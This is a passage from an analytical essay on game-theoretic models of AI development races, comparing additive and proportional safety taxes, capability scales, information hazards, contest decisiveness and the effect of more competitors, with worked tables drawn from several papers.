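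For example, suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, with e = 1 and τ = 1. Under the proportional tax, the leader's safety is 1 − 1/ρ, so the disaster risk is the laggard's capability divided by the leader's. If both capabilities are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ, this risk averages one half, however large µ is. The table compares the average risks, using Armstrong and colleagues' formula for the additive tax.

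| Range of capabilities | Additive tax | Proportional tax |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 67% | 50% |
| 0 to 2 | 42% | 50% |
| 0 to 10 | 10% | 50% |
| 1 to 2 | 67% | 81% |

The last row adds 1 to every capability instead of stretching the range. This doesn't change the risk under the additive tax, so the paper's reduction in risk comes from wider gaps between teams, not from greater capability itself. Under the proportional tax, the same change raises the risk from 50% to 81% because the teams are now closer together in relative terms.

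Under a proportional tax, the intuition about cutting corners still holds, but it corresponds to a lower τ rather than a higher µ. If the tax is proportional and the highest score wins, we cannot count on µ to rise and reduce the danger as AI improves.

### Hours and index points

Whether real progress doubles every developer's capability or adds a constant to it depends on the scale used to measure capability. Doubling every developer's capability adds 0.69 to the natural logarithm of each developer's capability, however large it was to begin with.

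METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures capability in hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it has an even chance of completing, where length is the time a human expert needs. METR found that an exponential trend fits the growth in horizons much better than a linear one. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, uses the logarithm of the horizon, which makes progress roughly linear.

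The institute also publishes a Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. According to Epoch AI, the leading score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024. Globaia, which charts the index, points out that the scale is arbitrary. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, so only the difference between two models' scores has meaning.

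This makes a proportional tax on index points meaningless. GPT-5.5 Pro, an OpenAI model from April 2026, scores about 162, so a 10% tax would lower its score by 16 points, or nearly 14 months of progress at the recent rate. If Epoch had chosen 30 and 50 as its fixed scores, the distances between models would be the same, but GPT-5.5 Pro would score 62 and the same tax would lower its score by 6 points, or about five months of progress. Epoch's similar index for mathematics shows why the zero point is arbitrary. Epoch assumes there that a model's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the model's ability minus the question's difficulty, so adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty would change no prediction.

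Hours have a natural zero, so both ratios and gaps are meaningful, but a gap in hours is a poor measure of a lead. *An axiomatization of difference-form contest success functions* (Cubel and Sanchez-Pages, 2016) quotes Hirshleifer's similar objection to the difference contest, that if only the difference in numbers mattered, 1,000 soldiers would have the same advantage over 999 as 3 have over 2. If horizons double every four months, roughly the recent pace, a lead of 3 hours to 2 amounts to more than two months of progress, while a lead of 1,000 hours to 999 amounts to about four hours of progress.

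Cubel and Sanchez-Pages show that a contest can depend on differences in strength without depending on the units of strength. In their version of the difference contest, the probability of winning, rather than the logarithm of the odds, rises with the difference. If that difference is between the logarithms of the contestants' strengths, the units cancel. With their simplest parameters, a contestant twice as strong as its rival wins about 85% of the time, whether the strengths are 2 and 1 or 2,000 and 1,000.

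*New contest success functions* (Chakravarty and Maharaj, 2014) characterises a family of contests that lie between the ratio and difference forms. In these contests, neither doubling every developer's capability nor adding the same amount to each would generally leave the odds unchanged, so even a tax that matched the contest might not make progress neutral.

Another reason to prefer ratios is that METR found similar exponential trends outside software, but with different absolute horizons. If a model's horizon in one field is always a tenth of its horizon in another, the ratio between two developers' horizons is the same in both fields, but a 10-hour gap in the second field is a 1-hour gap in the first.

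### Leads in months

People who follow AI often describe a lead as a number of months. If horizons double every four months, a developer four months behind always has half the leader's horizon, but the gap in hours grows. Suppose the leader's horizon is 8 hours and the laggard's is 4. After a year they are 64 and 32 hours, so the gap has grown from 4 hours to 32 although the lag is still four months.

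Under an additive tax measured in hours, this growth counts as a larger lead. If full safety takes 8 hours from a developer's capability, enmity is 1 and the highest score always wins, the leader's safety rises from 0.50 at the start to 1.00 four months later. A proportional tax of 1 also takes 8 hours from the leader at the start, but under it the leader's safety stays at 0.50 as long as the lag is four months.

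METR can't measure such a race for long with its present tasks. It considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable with them, and METR (2026) notes that the newest models fail relatively few of them. A test that is too easy can also understate a lead, because the leader has no room left to score higher.

Epoch's index has more room for scores to rise. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, scores 157.3, while the best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scores 162.5. At 14 points a year, the gap of 5 points is a little over four months of progress. This fits the release dates, since Kimi K3 scores slightly below GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released in March. But the 90% confidence interval for Kimi K3 is about 5 points wide, so the true lag could be a couple of months longer or shorter.

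These figures also cover only released models. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm's internal capabilities become observable only after a lag, because private models can be far ahead of public ones. If one developer releases its models with a shorter delay than another, the measured lead will be wrong even if the test is perfect.

A lag in months corresponds to a fixed gap in points only while the pace of progress is steady. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the average lag of Chinese models behind the US frontier at seven months since 2023. At 14 points a year, seven months is a gap of about 8 points. At 6 points a year, which Epoch gives for models without step-by-step reasoning, it would be 3.5. So if progress speeds up, the lead in points grows even when the lag in months stays constant. Epoch found strong evidence of acceleration in its index, METR's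 time horizons and mathematics, but none on WeirdML, a test where models get five attempts to submit working code without outside tools.

In some race models, only the differences between competitors matter, so nothing changes if they all advance by the same amount. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* includes capability only as the leading state's advantage Δ, so for a given Δ it makes no difference whether the two states are just starting or close to superintelligence. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan uses a difference contest in which the scores are arrival dates. Each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 1.08 in his calibration, and if all the laboratories arrived a month earlier, nobody's odds would change. A year's head start multiplies the odds by 2.5, which gives a laboratory a 55% chance of winning against two rivals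 who are level with each other.

If odds depend on months in this way, the effect of the tax depends on how many months of progress the precautions take away, and whether that number changes as AI improves. If precautions always remove 4 hours of horizon, they set back a developer with an 8-hour horizon by four months, but one with a 64-hour horizon by only about 11 days, so progress makes the setback much smaller. If they always halve the horizon, the setback is four months at every level, and progress has no effect. If stronger systems need disproportionately more work to make safe, the setback grows and progress makes the race more dangerous.

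General growth in computing power can also shorten the delay caused by an alignment tax. In Gan's calibration, each laboratory's computing power doubles every six months, and a laboratory that halves its research share arrives after 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay is this short because a slower laboratory reaches each later level of capability with more computing power. His formula implies that without this growth, and with the same 18 months at full speed, the slower laboratory would arrive after about 25.5 months. The growth therefore reduces the delay from about seven and a half months to four, and the laboratory's odds fall by 26% instead of 43%. Every laboratory faces a smaller penalty for slowing down, even though they start level and none gains a lead.

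## Does knowing rivals' capabilities make the race more dangerous?

Nearly every example so far assumes that developers know how strong their rivals are. Armstrong and colleagues drop this assumption to reach their best-known result, that knowing rivals' capabilities makes a race more dangerous. They call this an information hazard, a harm that comes from knowing something true.

"Racing to the Precipice" compares three cases. In the first, no developer knows any capability, not even its own. In the second, each developer knows only its own capability. In the third, every developer knows every capability. In all three, developers know that capabilities are drawn uniformly between 0 and µ.

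In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought the assumption that developers don't know their own capabilities was close to reality. Organisations knew what staff and money they had, but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

### Safety in each case

Suppose nobody knows any capability and the tax is additive with a rate of 1. All n developers then choose the same safety s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one of them cuts its safety by a small amount d, its probability of winning rises by d/µ. Each extra win is worth es, the difference between winning and losing. But the cut also makes its own AI less safe whenever it wins, which costs d/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

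s = µ/(en).

Now suppose each developer knows its own capability x and chooses a safety of cx, where c is the same for everyone. Its score is then (1 − c)x, so the strongest developer always wins, and a developer with capability x wins with probability (x/µ)^(n−1). If it cuts its safety by d, it scores as much as a developer with capability x + d/(1 − c), which raises its probability of winning by a fraction (n − 1)d/((1 − c)x). Each extra win is worth ecx, and the cut costs d per win. Capability cancels, leaving

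ec(n − 1)/(1 − c) = 1, so s = x/(1 + e(n − 1)).

Stronger developers are therefore safer. The paper reaches the same formula by a slightly different route.

It doesn't consider a proportional tax, but the same reasoning works. Suppose every developer chooses the same safety s. If one of them cuts its safety by d, its score rises by a fraction τd/(1 − τs), and its probability of winning rises by n − 1 times that fraction, whatever its capability. The gain and the cost are equal when

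es(n − 1)τ/(1 − τs) = 1, so s = 1/(τ(1 + e(n − 1))).

Capability no longer appears in the formula, so a developer that learns its own capability has no reason to change its safety. The first two cases therefore give the same result.

If everyone knows every capability, the leader chooses the highest safety level that doesn't provoke the laggard, as in the earlier sections. The table compares the average disaster risk for two developers with a tax rate of 1.

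| Tax | Enmity | Nobody knows any | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, µ = 0.4 | 0.5 | 60% | 82% | 73% |
| Additive, µ = 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Additive, µ = 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Proportional, any µ | 0.5 | 33% | 33% | 39% |
| Additive, µ = 0.4 | 1 | 80% | 87% | 87% |
| Proportional, any µ | 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Under the additive tax, ignorance is much safer than either kind of knowledge. With µ = 0.4 and enmity of 0.5, developers that know nothing about capabilities all choose a safety of 0.40. If they know their own capabilities, even the strongest chooses only 0.27. Because strong developers take more precautions than weak ones, the scores bunch between 0 and 0.13, and a developer that cuts safety slightly overtakes more rivals than it would if the scores were spread between 0 and 0.4.

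When each developer knows only its own capability, the danger comes from weak developers, and a weak developer wins only if all the others are weak too. When capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. As µ grows, the chance that all developers are weak falls faster than the chance of a close race, so public knowledge eventually becomes more dangerous than private knowledge. With two developers and enmity of 0.5, this happens when µ passes about 1.67.

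Under the proportional tax, public knowledge of capabilities raises the risk by six percentage points when enmity is 0.5 and has no effect when enmity is 1. At enmity 0.5, the risk is 33% if the laggard is half as strong as the leader, which is the average case. The risk is also 33% when nobody knows anyone's capability. But the risk rises faster as the laggard gets closer to the leader, so close races raise the average risk more than distant races lower it.

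### When the information hazard returns

The information hazard can persist under a proportional tax. The results in the table assume that capabilities start at 0, so some developers are many times stronger than others. If capabilities instead lie between 1 and 2, with the tax rate still 1, the same method gives a different result. When each of two developers knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety of (x − 1)/((1 + e)x), so the weakest possible developer takes no precautions. At e = 0.5, the disaster risk is 60% if neither knows any capabilities, 74% if each knows only its own and 69% if each knows both. The ranking is the same as under the additive tax with µ = 0.4. When developers have similar capabilities, a proportional tax takes nearly the same amount from each, so it behaves much like an additive one.

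Knowing rivals' capabilities also makes the race more dangerous again when the tax rate is lower. If τ = 0.5, e = 1 and capabilities start at 0, two developers that know neither capability, or only their own, choose full safety. If they know both, the leader chooses full safety only when its capability is at least twice the laggard's, and the average risk is 25%.

The table also shows that at e = 1, knowing only your own capability is exactly as dangerous as knowing everyone's, under both taxes. This follows from revenue equivalence, a result in auction theory. Here a developer gains nothing if its rival wins, so the race is like an auction in which capability is the value of the prize and the score is the bid. If each bidder knows only its own value, it bids what it expects the next-highest value to be, assuming that its own is the highest. If all the values are public, the top bidder just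 has to match the next-highest value. The average winning bid is the same in both cases, as long as no developer reaches full safety, where extra capability can't make it any safer. Armstrong and colleagues write that private knowledge is safer than public knowledge at maximal enmity, but by their own formulas the two are equally safe until µ exceeds 1.

### Adding luck

In all these cases the highest score wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager question this rule because a laboratory that is behind may still make the crucial discovery first. In their example, Enrico Fermi was the first to use graphite to slow neutrons in a nuclear reactor, although Soviet scientists had already discovered that it could do this and failed to apply it.

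*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* applies the same three cases to a difference contest with an additive tax. When the decisiveness m is low, luck matters so much that developers gain little by cutting corners, and the race is perfectly safe whatever they know. As m rises, the risk grows in almost every case the paper examines.

Knowing no one's capabilities is still never more dangerous than knowing only your own. But public knowledge is now safer than private knowledge unless the race is very decisive. With µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, the ranking switches at about m = 6. At these values, the difference disappears again in the limit where luck plays no part, where the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a disaster risk of about 49% in both cases. The working paper also gives a condition on µ under which public knowledge is more dangerous in this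 limit, but the condition seems to contain a cube where those formulas give a square. At enmity of 0.5, the cube would put the threshold at 2.4 instead of 1.67.

A decisiveness of 6 is high. If one of two developers with equal scores dropped from full safety to none, its odds of winning would rise from even to about 400 to 1. In Gan's calibrated model of three laboratories, a laboratory that halves its research share loses only about a quarter of its odds. The two models measure caution differently and Gan's numbers are illustrative, but the comparison suggests that an AI race could fall well within the range where public knowledge is safer.

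A simpler example shows how the ranking can switch. Suppose each of two developers has a capability of 1 or 2 with equal probability, enmity is 1 and the tax rate is 1. The table gives the average disaster risk, calculated from the condition for the best choice of safety. Its last two rows use a proportional tax in a ratio contest, a combination the paper doesn't consider.

| Tax and contest | m | Nobody knows any | Each knows its own | Everyone knows both |
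|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, difference | 2 | 0% | 4.5% | 3.9% |
| Additive, difference | 4 | 7% | 21% | 32% |
| Proportional, ratio | 2 | 45% | 47% | 48% |
| Proportional, ratio | 4 | 55% | 59% | 61% |

In the difference contest with m = 2, two developers that know they are equal are both fully safe. A weak developer that doesn't know its rival's strength chooses a safety of 0.86, because it might be facing a strong one. At m = 4, developers that know they are equal halve their safety to 0.50, which makes public knowledge the most dangerous case. Developers that know only their own capabilities also reduce their safety, but the strong ones still choose 0.95.

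Emery-Xu and colleagues explain the switch in a similar way. When all the developers know the race is close, a small cut in safety changes the probability of winning by an amount proportional to m, so they become much safer as m falls. A developer that doesn't know its rival's capability responds more slowly to a fall in m.

Under the proportional tax, public knowledge is the most dangerous case at both levels of decisiveness and at m = 1, but the differences between cases are at most six percentage points. In this example, publishing capabilities matters much less under a proportional tax in a ratio contest than under an additive tax in a decisive difference contest.

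### Does decisiveness always raise the risk?

The effect of decisiveness depends less on the form of the tax than the information ranking does. The table shows how much safety two developers choose when both have capability 2 and know they are equal, with e = 1 and τ = 1. The values come from the formulas in the previous section.

| Tax and contest | m = 2 | m = 4 | m = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, difference | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
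| Proportional, ratio | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Additive, ratio | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Proportional, difference | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

In all four rows, safety falls towards zero as m grows, because each precaution lowers the developer's probability of winning by more. A multiplicative tax is the exception, because equal developers have even odds at any m.

If one developer is ahead, the disaster risk can eventually fall as the race becomes more decisive. In a difference contest with an additive tax, capabilities of 1.5 and 1, and enmity of 1, the risk rises from 39% at decisiveness m = 4 to 59% at m = 20. It is 50% when the highest score always wins, because the reckless laggard then has no chance of winning. In simulations by Emery-Xu and colleagues, the risk also declines mildly above m = 20 when capabilities are public.

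### Evidence from past races

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare their results with the history of weapons and space programmes. In the late 1950s, American estimates put the Soviet Union far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning them out "like sausages". The United States hurried to build its own, and by 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had four. Public knowledge of the Soviet total might have prevented the rush.

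Learning about a rival's capabilities can also speed up a race, as happened after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. The United States had given its satellite programme low priority because it underestimated Soviet progress. When the launch revealed that the two countries were close, the United States sped up its programme and launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, hid its nuclear weapons programme and didn't set off a race with its rivals.

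Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb to illustrate decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists on all sides were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American government could forecast fairly accurately when it would have a bomb, and it was spending far more to build one. They interpret this as the race becoming more decisive and therefore more dangerous.

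The cases fit the model only loosely. A fast missile build-up isn't the same as skipping precautions, and the paper grants that the Space Race was probably less risky than many other technology races. The cases were also chosen to illustrate the model, so they are weak evidence for it.

Emery-Xu and colleagues advise that revealing capabilities seems beneficial in the early, uncertain stages of a technology, while secrecy may be safer once the path is clear. In their forum summary, they also warn readers not to rely too heavily on any one model, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues instead advise sharing more when capabilities and enmity are low and keeping secrets when either is higher, though they add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

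Both papers treat what the developers know as fixed, but developers can also publish their progress, hide it or spy on rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that Soviet spying probably brought the Soviet bomb forward by a year or two. A spy may steal a rival's technology as well as learn how advanced it is, so spying can change both the lead and what the developers know.

In one extension of their model, the loser's precautions also affect the disaster risk, for example because both states run dangerous tests before the race ends. This makes every information case more dangerous, because each state receives less of the benefit of its own care and so takes less care. If the winner's and loser's precautions count equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows any capability, the formula gives 45% less safety than if only the winner's precautions counted.

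### Watching a rival slow down

Neither Armstrong and colleagues' model nor Emery-Xu and colleagues' model lets developers respond to each other's choices. In a race that unfolds over time, developers may also want to know whether a rival is holding back. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach.

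In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can avoid risk by keeping pace with a rising safety threshold, but they are more tempted to race ahead when new capabilities are hidden. In that version, a firm deploys each new internal model after a fixed lag. Until then, the model is invisible to the rival, earns no profits and adds no risk.

Suppose the threshold advances at half the firms' top speed, and a firm's profits grow at a rate of 2 with its own capability and fall at a rate of 1 with its rival's. One unit of time is how long a racing firm takes to raise its capability by 1. The firms discount future profits at a rate of 3, and the hazard is constant whenever the leading firm is above the threshold. The paper's formulas then give the longest lag at which the firms can sustain the shared pace.

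| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag that sustains pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any |

A firm has more to lose by racing in secret when disaster is more likely, so the firms can tolerate longer lags. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, even where pacing is possible. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators inside the laboratories could shorten the lag by tracking models before release.

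Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study a harsher version in which a firm that stops can never restart. Advancing the technology creates risk, and the risk ends when both firms have stopped. If each firm immediately sees the other stop, both stop by a certain technology level, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will follow. That level may still be too high. In one example, a firm whose rival never left the starting point would stop at a technology level of about 1.9, while two competing firms can continue to about 3.5.

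If news of a stop arrives only after a random delay, the first firm to stop falls behind while its rival keeps racing, and the danger continues. When the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. When it is short, the firms always stop eventually, though each would like the other to stop first.

Faster detection doesn't always help if each firm suspects that its rival might be a type that never stops. With little trust, the firms race until disaster. With intermediate trust, either stopping at once or racing to disaster can be an equilibrium. If detection gets somewhat faster, a firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, so stopping at once may no longer be an equilibrium. It becomes one again only if detection is faster still.

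These results don't depend on the form of the tax, because neither model deducts safety from a score. Instead, a firm that slows down loses time, and information matters because it lets a rival respond by slowing down too. The results therefore don't contradict the finding that developers can be more dangerous when they know each other's capabilities. In the model behind that finding, a developer that learns its rival is close has a reason to cut its safety and no way to agree with the rival on anything better.

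An inspector who checks whether a laboratory has slowed down will usually also learn how advanced it is. If the race is close and decisive, publishing everything the inspector finds could give the trailing laboratory a reason to cut corners. A report that said only whether the laboratory had kept to the agreed pace would reveal less about its lead and still let its rival respond to a violation.

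## Do more competitors make the race more dangerous?

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability. With enmity of 0.5, an additive tax of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 5, going from two teams to five lowers the disaster risk from 3.0% to 1.3%. With capabilities between 0 and 2, the same change raises the risk from 19% to 44%.

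The table shows the risk for two teams and for five, with the same enmity and a tax rate of 1. The figures for the additive tax come from the paper's formulas, and those for the proportional tax come from the method in the previous section.

| Tax | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, µ = 2 | 0% → 20% | 19% → 44% | 23% → 45% |
| Additive, µ = 5 | 0% → 0% | 3.0% → 1.3% | 10% → 22% |
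| Proportional, any µ | 33% → 67% | 33% → 67% | 39% → 69% |

A footnote in the paper explains the fall from 3.0% to 1.3%. When capabilities are private, only weak teams take risks, and a winner who beat many rivals is less likely to be weak. But more competition also makes every team less careful. The capability at which a team takes full precautions is 1.5 with two teams and 3 with five. At µ = 5, the chance that every team falls below this threshold is 9% with two teams and 7.8% with five. When this happens, the winner's average risk is a third with two teams but only a sixth with five, because the best of five weak teams is usually close to the threshold. At µ = 2, no team can reach a capability of 3, so with five teams every winner takes some risk.

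Adding teams lowers the risk only up to a point. At µ = 5 the risk is lowest with four teams. With eight it is 4.8%, higher than with two, and with twenty it is 55%. The threshold for full safety keeps rising as teams join, while no team's capability can exceed µ.

Under the proportional tax, a team's safety doesn't depend on its capability when capabilities start at 0. Adding teams then only increases the risk, because a stronger winner is no safer than a weak one. More teams can still lower the risk if even the weakest team is fairly strong and the tax is light. With capabilities between 1 and 2 and a tax of 0.1, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 1.0% to 0.2%. With a tax of 1, the same change raises the risk from 74% to 85%.

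### Equal developers

If every developer has the same capability, a larger field does not make the winner stronger, so adding developers affects safety only through competition. The factor 1 − P in the relative win loss of a ratio or difference contest is (n − 1)/n for n equal developers. It rises from 1/2 with two developers to 4/5 with five, so each precaution reduces a developer's chance of winning by a larger proportion. The table gives each developer's safety when capability is 2, decisiveness is 4, and enmity and the tax rate are both 1.

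| Tax and contest | 2 developers | 3 | 5 | Very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, difference | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Proportional, ratio | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Additive, ratio | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Proportional, difference | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

Adding developers lowers safety in every row, but only by a limited amount. In the difference contests, the harm is limited because (n − 1)/n can't exceed 1, and the third developer does half of all the harm that further entry can do. Under a multiplicative tax with rescaling, safety falls from 0.67 with two developers to 0.56 with five. The number of developers has no effect if the lost probability goes to nobody or is shared equally among the rivals.

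### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

In the models so far, each new competitor brings its own capability. In practice, a new laboratory may hire its researchers from existing ones and compete with them for chips. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. They find that when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, which raises both total speed and the risk of doom once AGI arrives.

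An example, which isn't from their paper, shows how this can happen. Suppose each developer wins with a probability equal to its share of all spending on speed, enmity is 1, and full safety costs 2.5 units of resources. This is an additive tax in a ratio contest with m = 1. If two developers have 3 units each, each spends 2 on safety and 1 on speed, and the disaster risk is 20%. If five developers share the same 6 units, each has 1.2 and spends 0.67 on safety and 0.53 on speed. Total spending on speed rises from 2 to 2.67, and the risk rises to 73%.

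Most of that increase comes from dividing the pool, since the risk would be only 33% if all five developers had 3 units each. Under an additive tax, each developer has to repeat the same precautions with a smaller budget. Under a proportional tax of 0.83, the risk with two developers is also 20%, but with five it is 33% whether they divide the pool or have 3 units each, because a given level of safety takes the same share of any budget. Merging laboratories would therefore reduce the risk much more under an additive tax.

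Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues identify a critical number of firms. With fewer firms than this, a firm that achieves AGI can expect to gain from it, but with more, firms still race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it raises the risk of doom on one side of the critical number and lowers it on the other. In a summary from UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, Dziuda explains that firms keep racing because a catastrophe would harm them whether or not they had joined the race, so they may as well join and hope to win.

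According to the summary, extra resources can make AI safer when few firms compete, because each firm can spend more on safety as well as on capability. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. In the simple example, extra resources help regardless of the number of developers, so it can't explain why their effect changes sign. But the example ignores timing, and in the paper extra resources always make AGI arrive sooner.

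Adding a competitor might also make the race safer if the newcomer is unusually careful. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project can improve welfare in some circumstances. Whether it does probably depends on how strong the project is. In a difference contest with m = 4, an additive tax of 1 and enmity of 1, two developers with capability 1 face a disaster risk of 50%. A third ordinary developer would raise the risk to 63%. A public project with capability 1 that always took full precautions would leave the risk at about 50%, because the project would win only 6% of the time. With capability 2, the project would win 63% of the time and cut the risk to 26%, although the two private developers would take fewer precautions than before.

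### The contest and the shared hazard

Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates two reasons why competing laboratories go too fast. First, arriving earlier improves a laboratory's odds of winning a commercial prize. Second, a catastrophe harms every laboratory, but each considers only the harm to itself.

The model covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. A laboratory can delay its arrival by spending less of its computation on research into capabilities, which gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate. With N laboratories, each accepts another month of delay only if the month would reduce the cumulative hazard by at least

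Nr + κ(N − 1)Π/(Π + NB).

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ is the decisiveness of the contest per month of head start, Π is the prize, and B is what each surviving laboratory keeps whoever wins. If the laboratories followed a common rule, they would accept a month of delay for a reduction of r. The first term is larger than r because each laboratory counts only 1/N of the hazard that its own speed adds, and the second term comes from the contest. For three laboratories, the sum is the 8.3% mentioned earlier, and the common rule gives 0.25%.

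The table gives the results of the calibration. Research can't exceed 95% of computation because the model reserves 5% for safety.

| Laboratories | Required hazard reduction per month | Share spent on research | Takeoff period | Catastrophe risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, racing | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3, racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4, racing | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
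| 3, common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan emphasises that these numbers are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% risk come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan then chose the contest's decisiveness so that three racing laboratories would spend half of their computation on research. The model therefore can't predict how fast laboratories will race, but it can show which of the two forces is needed to explain a race at that assumed speed.

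Removing the contest, so that the prize no longer depended on speed, would cut the risk from 75% to 12% and close 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each laboratory first counted all of the hazard it creates, the risk would fall to 33%, and removing the contest would then close the remaining 39% of the gap. The order matters because the two effects multiply each other. A laboratory that ignores two thirds of the hazard needs only a third of the private gain to justify the same speed. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap.

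The contest's average contribution falls to 44% if racing carries a 25% risk rather than 75%. In the original calibration, halving the contest's decisiveness cuts the racing risk to 49%, and doubling it raises the risk to 81%. The calibration fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months or the risk at full speed is below about 12%, because no value of κ would then lead the laboratories to spend exactly half of their computation on research.

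UChicago Harris reports that, in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, rivals should slow down if one firm makes a convincing commitment to caution. Gan's calibration suggests that this might achieve little. If one of three laboratories adopts the common rule's research share, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, which is about a quarter of the reduction the common rule would achieve. If every laboratory immediately published all its capability findings, they would slow to the common rule's pace because none could get ahead, and the number of laboratories would stop mattering.

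Laboratories in the table race harder as their number grows partly because Gan assumes that the industry's total hazard at any given speed stays fixed, so a new laboratory makes each existing one less dangerous. This assumption isolates the effect of competition on incentives, but it is an odd description of an actual new entrant.

Another version fixes each laboratory's hazard instead. The required reductions are then 7.5% for two laboratories, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. Five laboratories race no harder than two, but together they create two and a half times as much hazard. In the calibration, total risk still rises with every laboratory added, up to the five that Gan considers.

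### When two competitors are the worst case

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In his model, each player chooses how tightly to restrain a technology. Looser restraint makes the technology stronger, and a ratio contest determines the winner. But if any player's technology exceeds an unknown critical strength, everyone suffers a catastrophe.

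His historical example is the Manhattan Project, where some physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. If a bomb of a given size were safe, a second bomb of that size would be safe too, so this risk depends only on the largest bomb anyone builds.

In this model, the risk of catastrophe is lowest with one developer and highest with two. The table, calculated from the model's formula, gives this risk when the prize is worth a tenth of what a player would lose in a catastrophe.

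| Players | Risk at m = 3 | Risk at m = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21% |

These are the risks in the safest equilibrium. Another equilibrium always exists in which nobody shows any restraint, because a player that holds back alone doesn't make anyone safer. The decline from two players onward also requires the prize to be worth no more than the loss from a catastrophe. Polborn considers this a mild assumption, since anyone who violated it would prefer a 50-50 chance of winning or catastrophe to losing the race without a catastrophe.

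More competitors make players more careful in Polborn's model but less careful in Armstrong and colleagues' race. In Polborn's model, a player with more rivals gains less from cutting corners, because a small advantage is less likely to be enough to beat everyone. The added risk of catastrophe hardly falls, because a careless player can cause one even if it would have lost the contest. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, a loser's carelessness harms nobody, so the added risk falls as more teams join and each becomes less likely to win. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the gain from cutting corners doesn't fall at all, because a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has.

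The contest gives each player the same incentive in Polborn's model as in Gan's version with a fixed hazard per laboratory. In both, it is proportional to

(N − 1)z / (N(N + z)),

where z is the prize divided by what a player would lose in a catastrophe even if a rival won the prize. When z is 1 or less, this is never higher than with two players. When z is 3, as in Gan's calibration, it is highest with three. The models reach different conclusions about total risk because Gan adds up the hazards of all the laboratories, whereas Polborn counts only the most reckless player's.

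### Whose AI can cause the disaster?

To test this difference in the race model used throughout, suppose equal developers with capability 1 compete in a ratio contest with m = 1, a tax rate of 1 and enmity of 0.5. The payoffs are those of Armstrong and colleagues, but the table compares three assumptions about whose AI could cause a disaster.

| Developers | Only the winner's | Only the least careful developer's | Any developer's |
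|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 14% | 27% |
| 3 | 25% | 14% | 37% |
| 5 | 29% | 12% | 47% |
| 10 | 31% | 8% | 54% |

In the last two columns, developers choose the same safety, which rises from 0.86 with two developers to 0.92 with ten. If only the least careful developer matters, this extra care lowers the risk. If each AI can independently cause a disaster, ten developers are still more dangerous than two, despite the extra care. The middle column again shows the safest of several equilibria.

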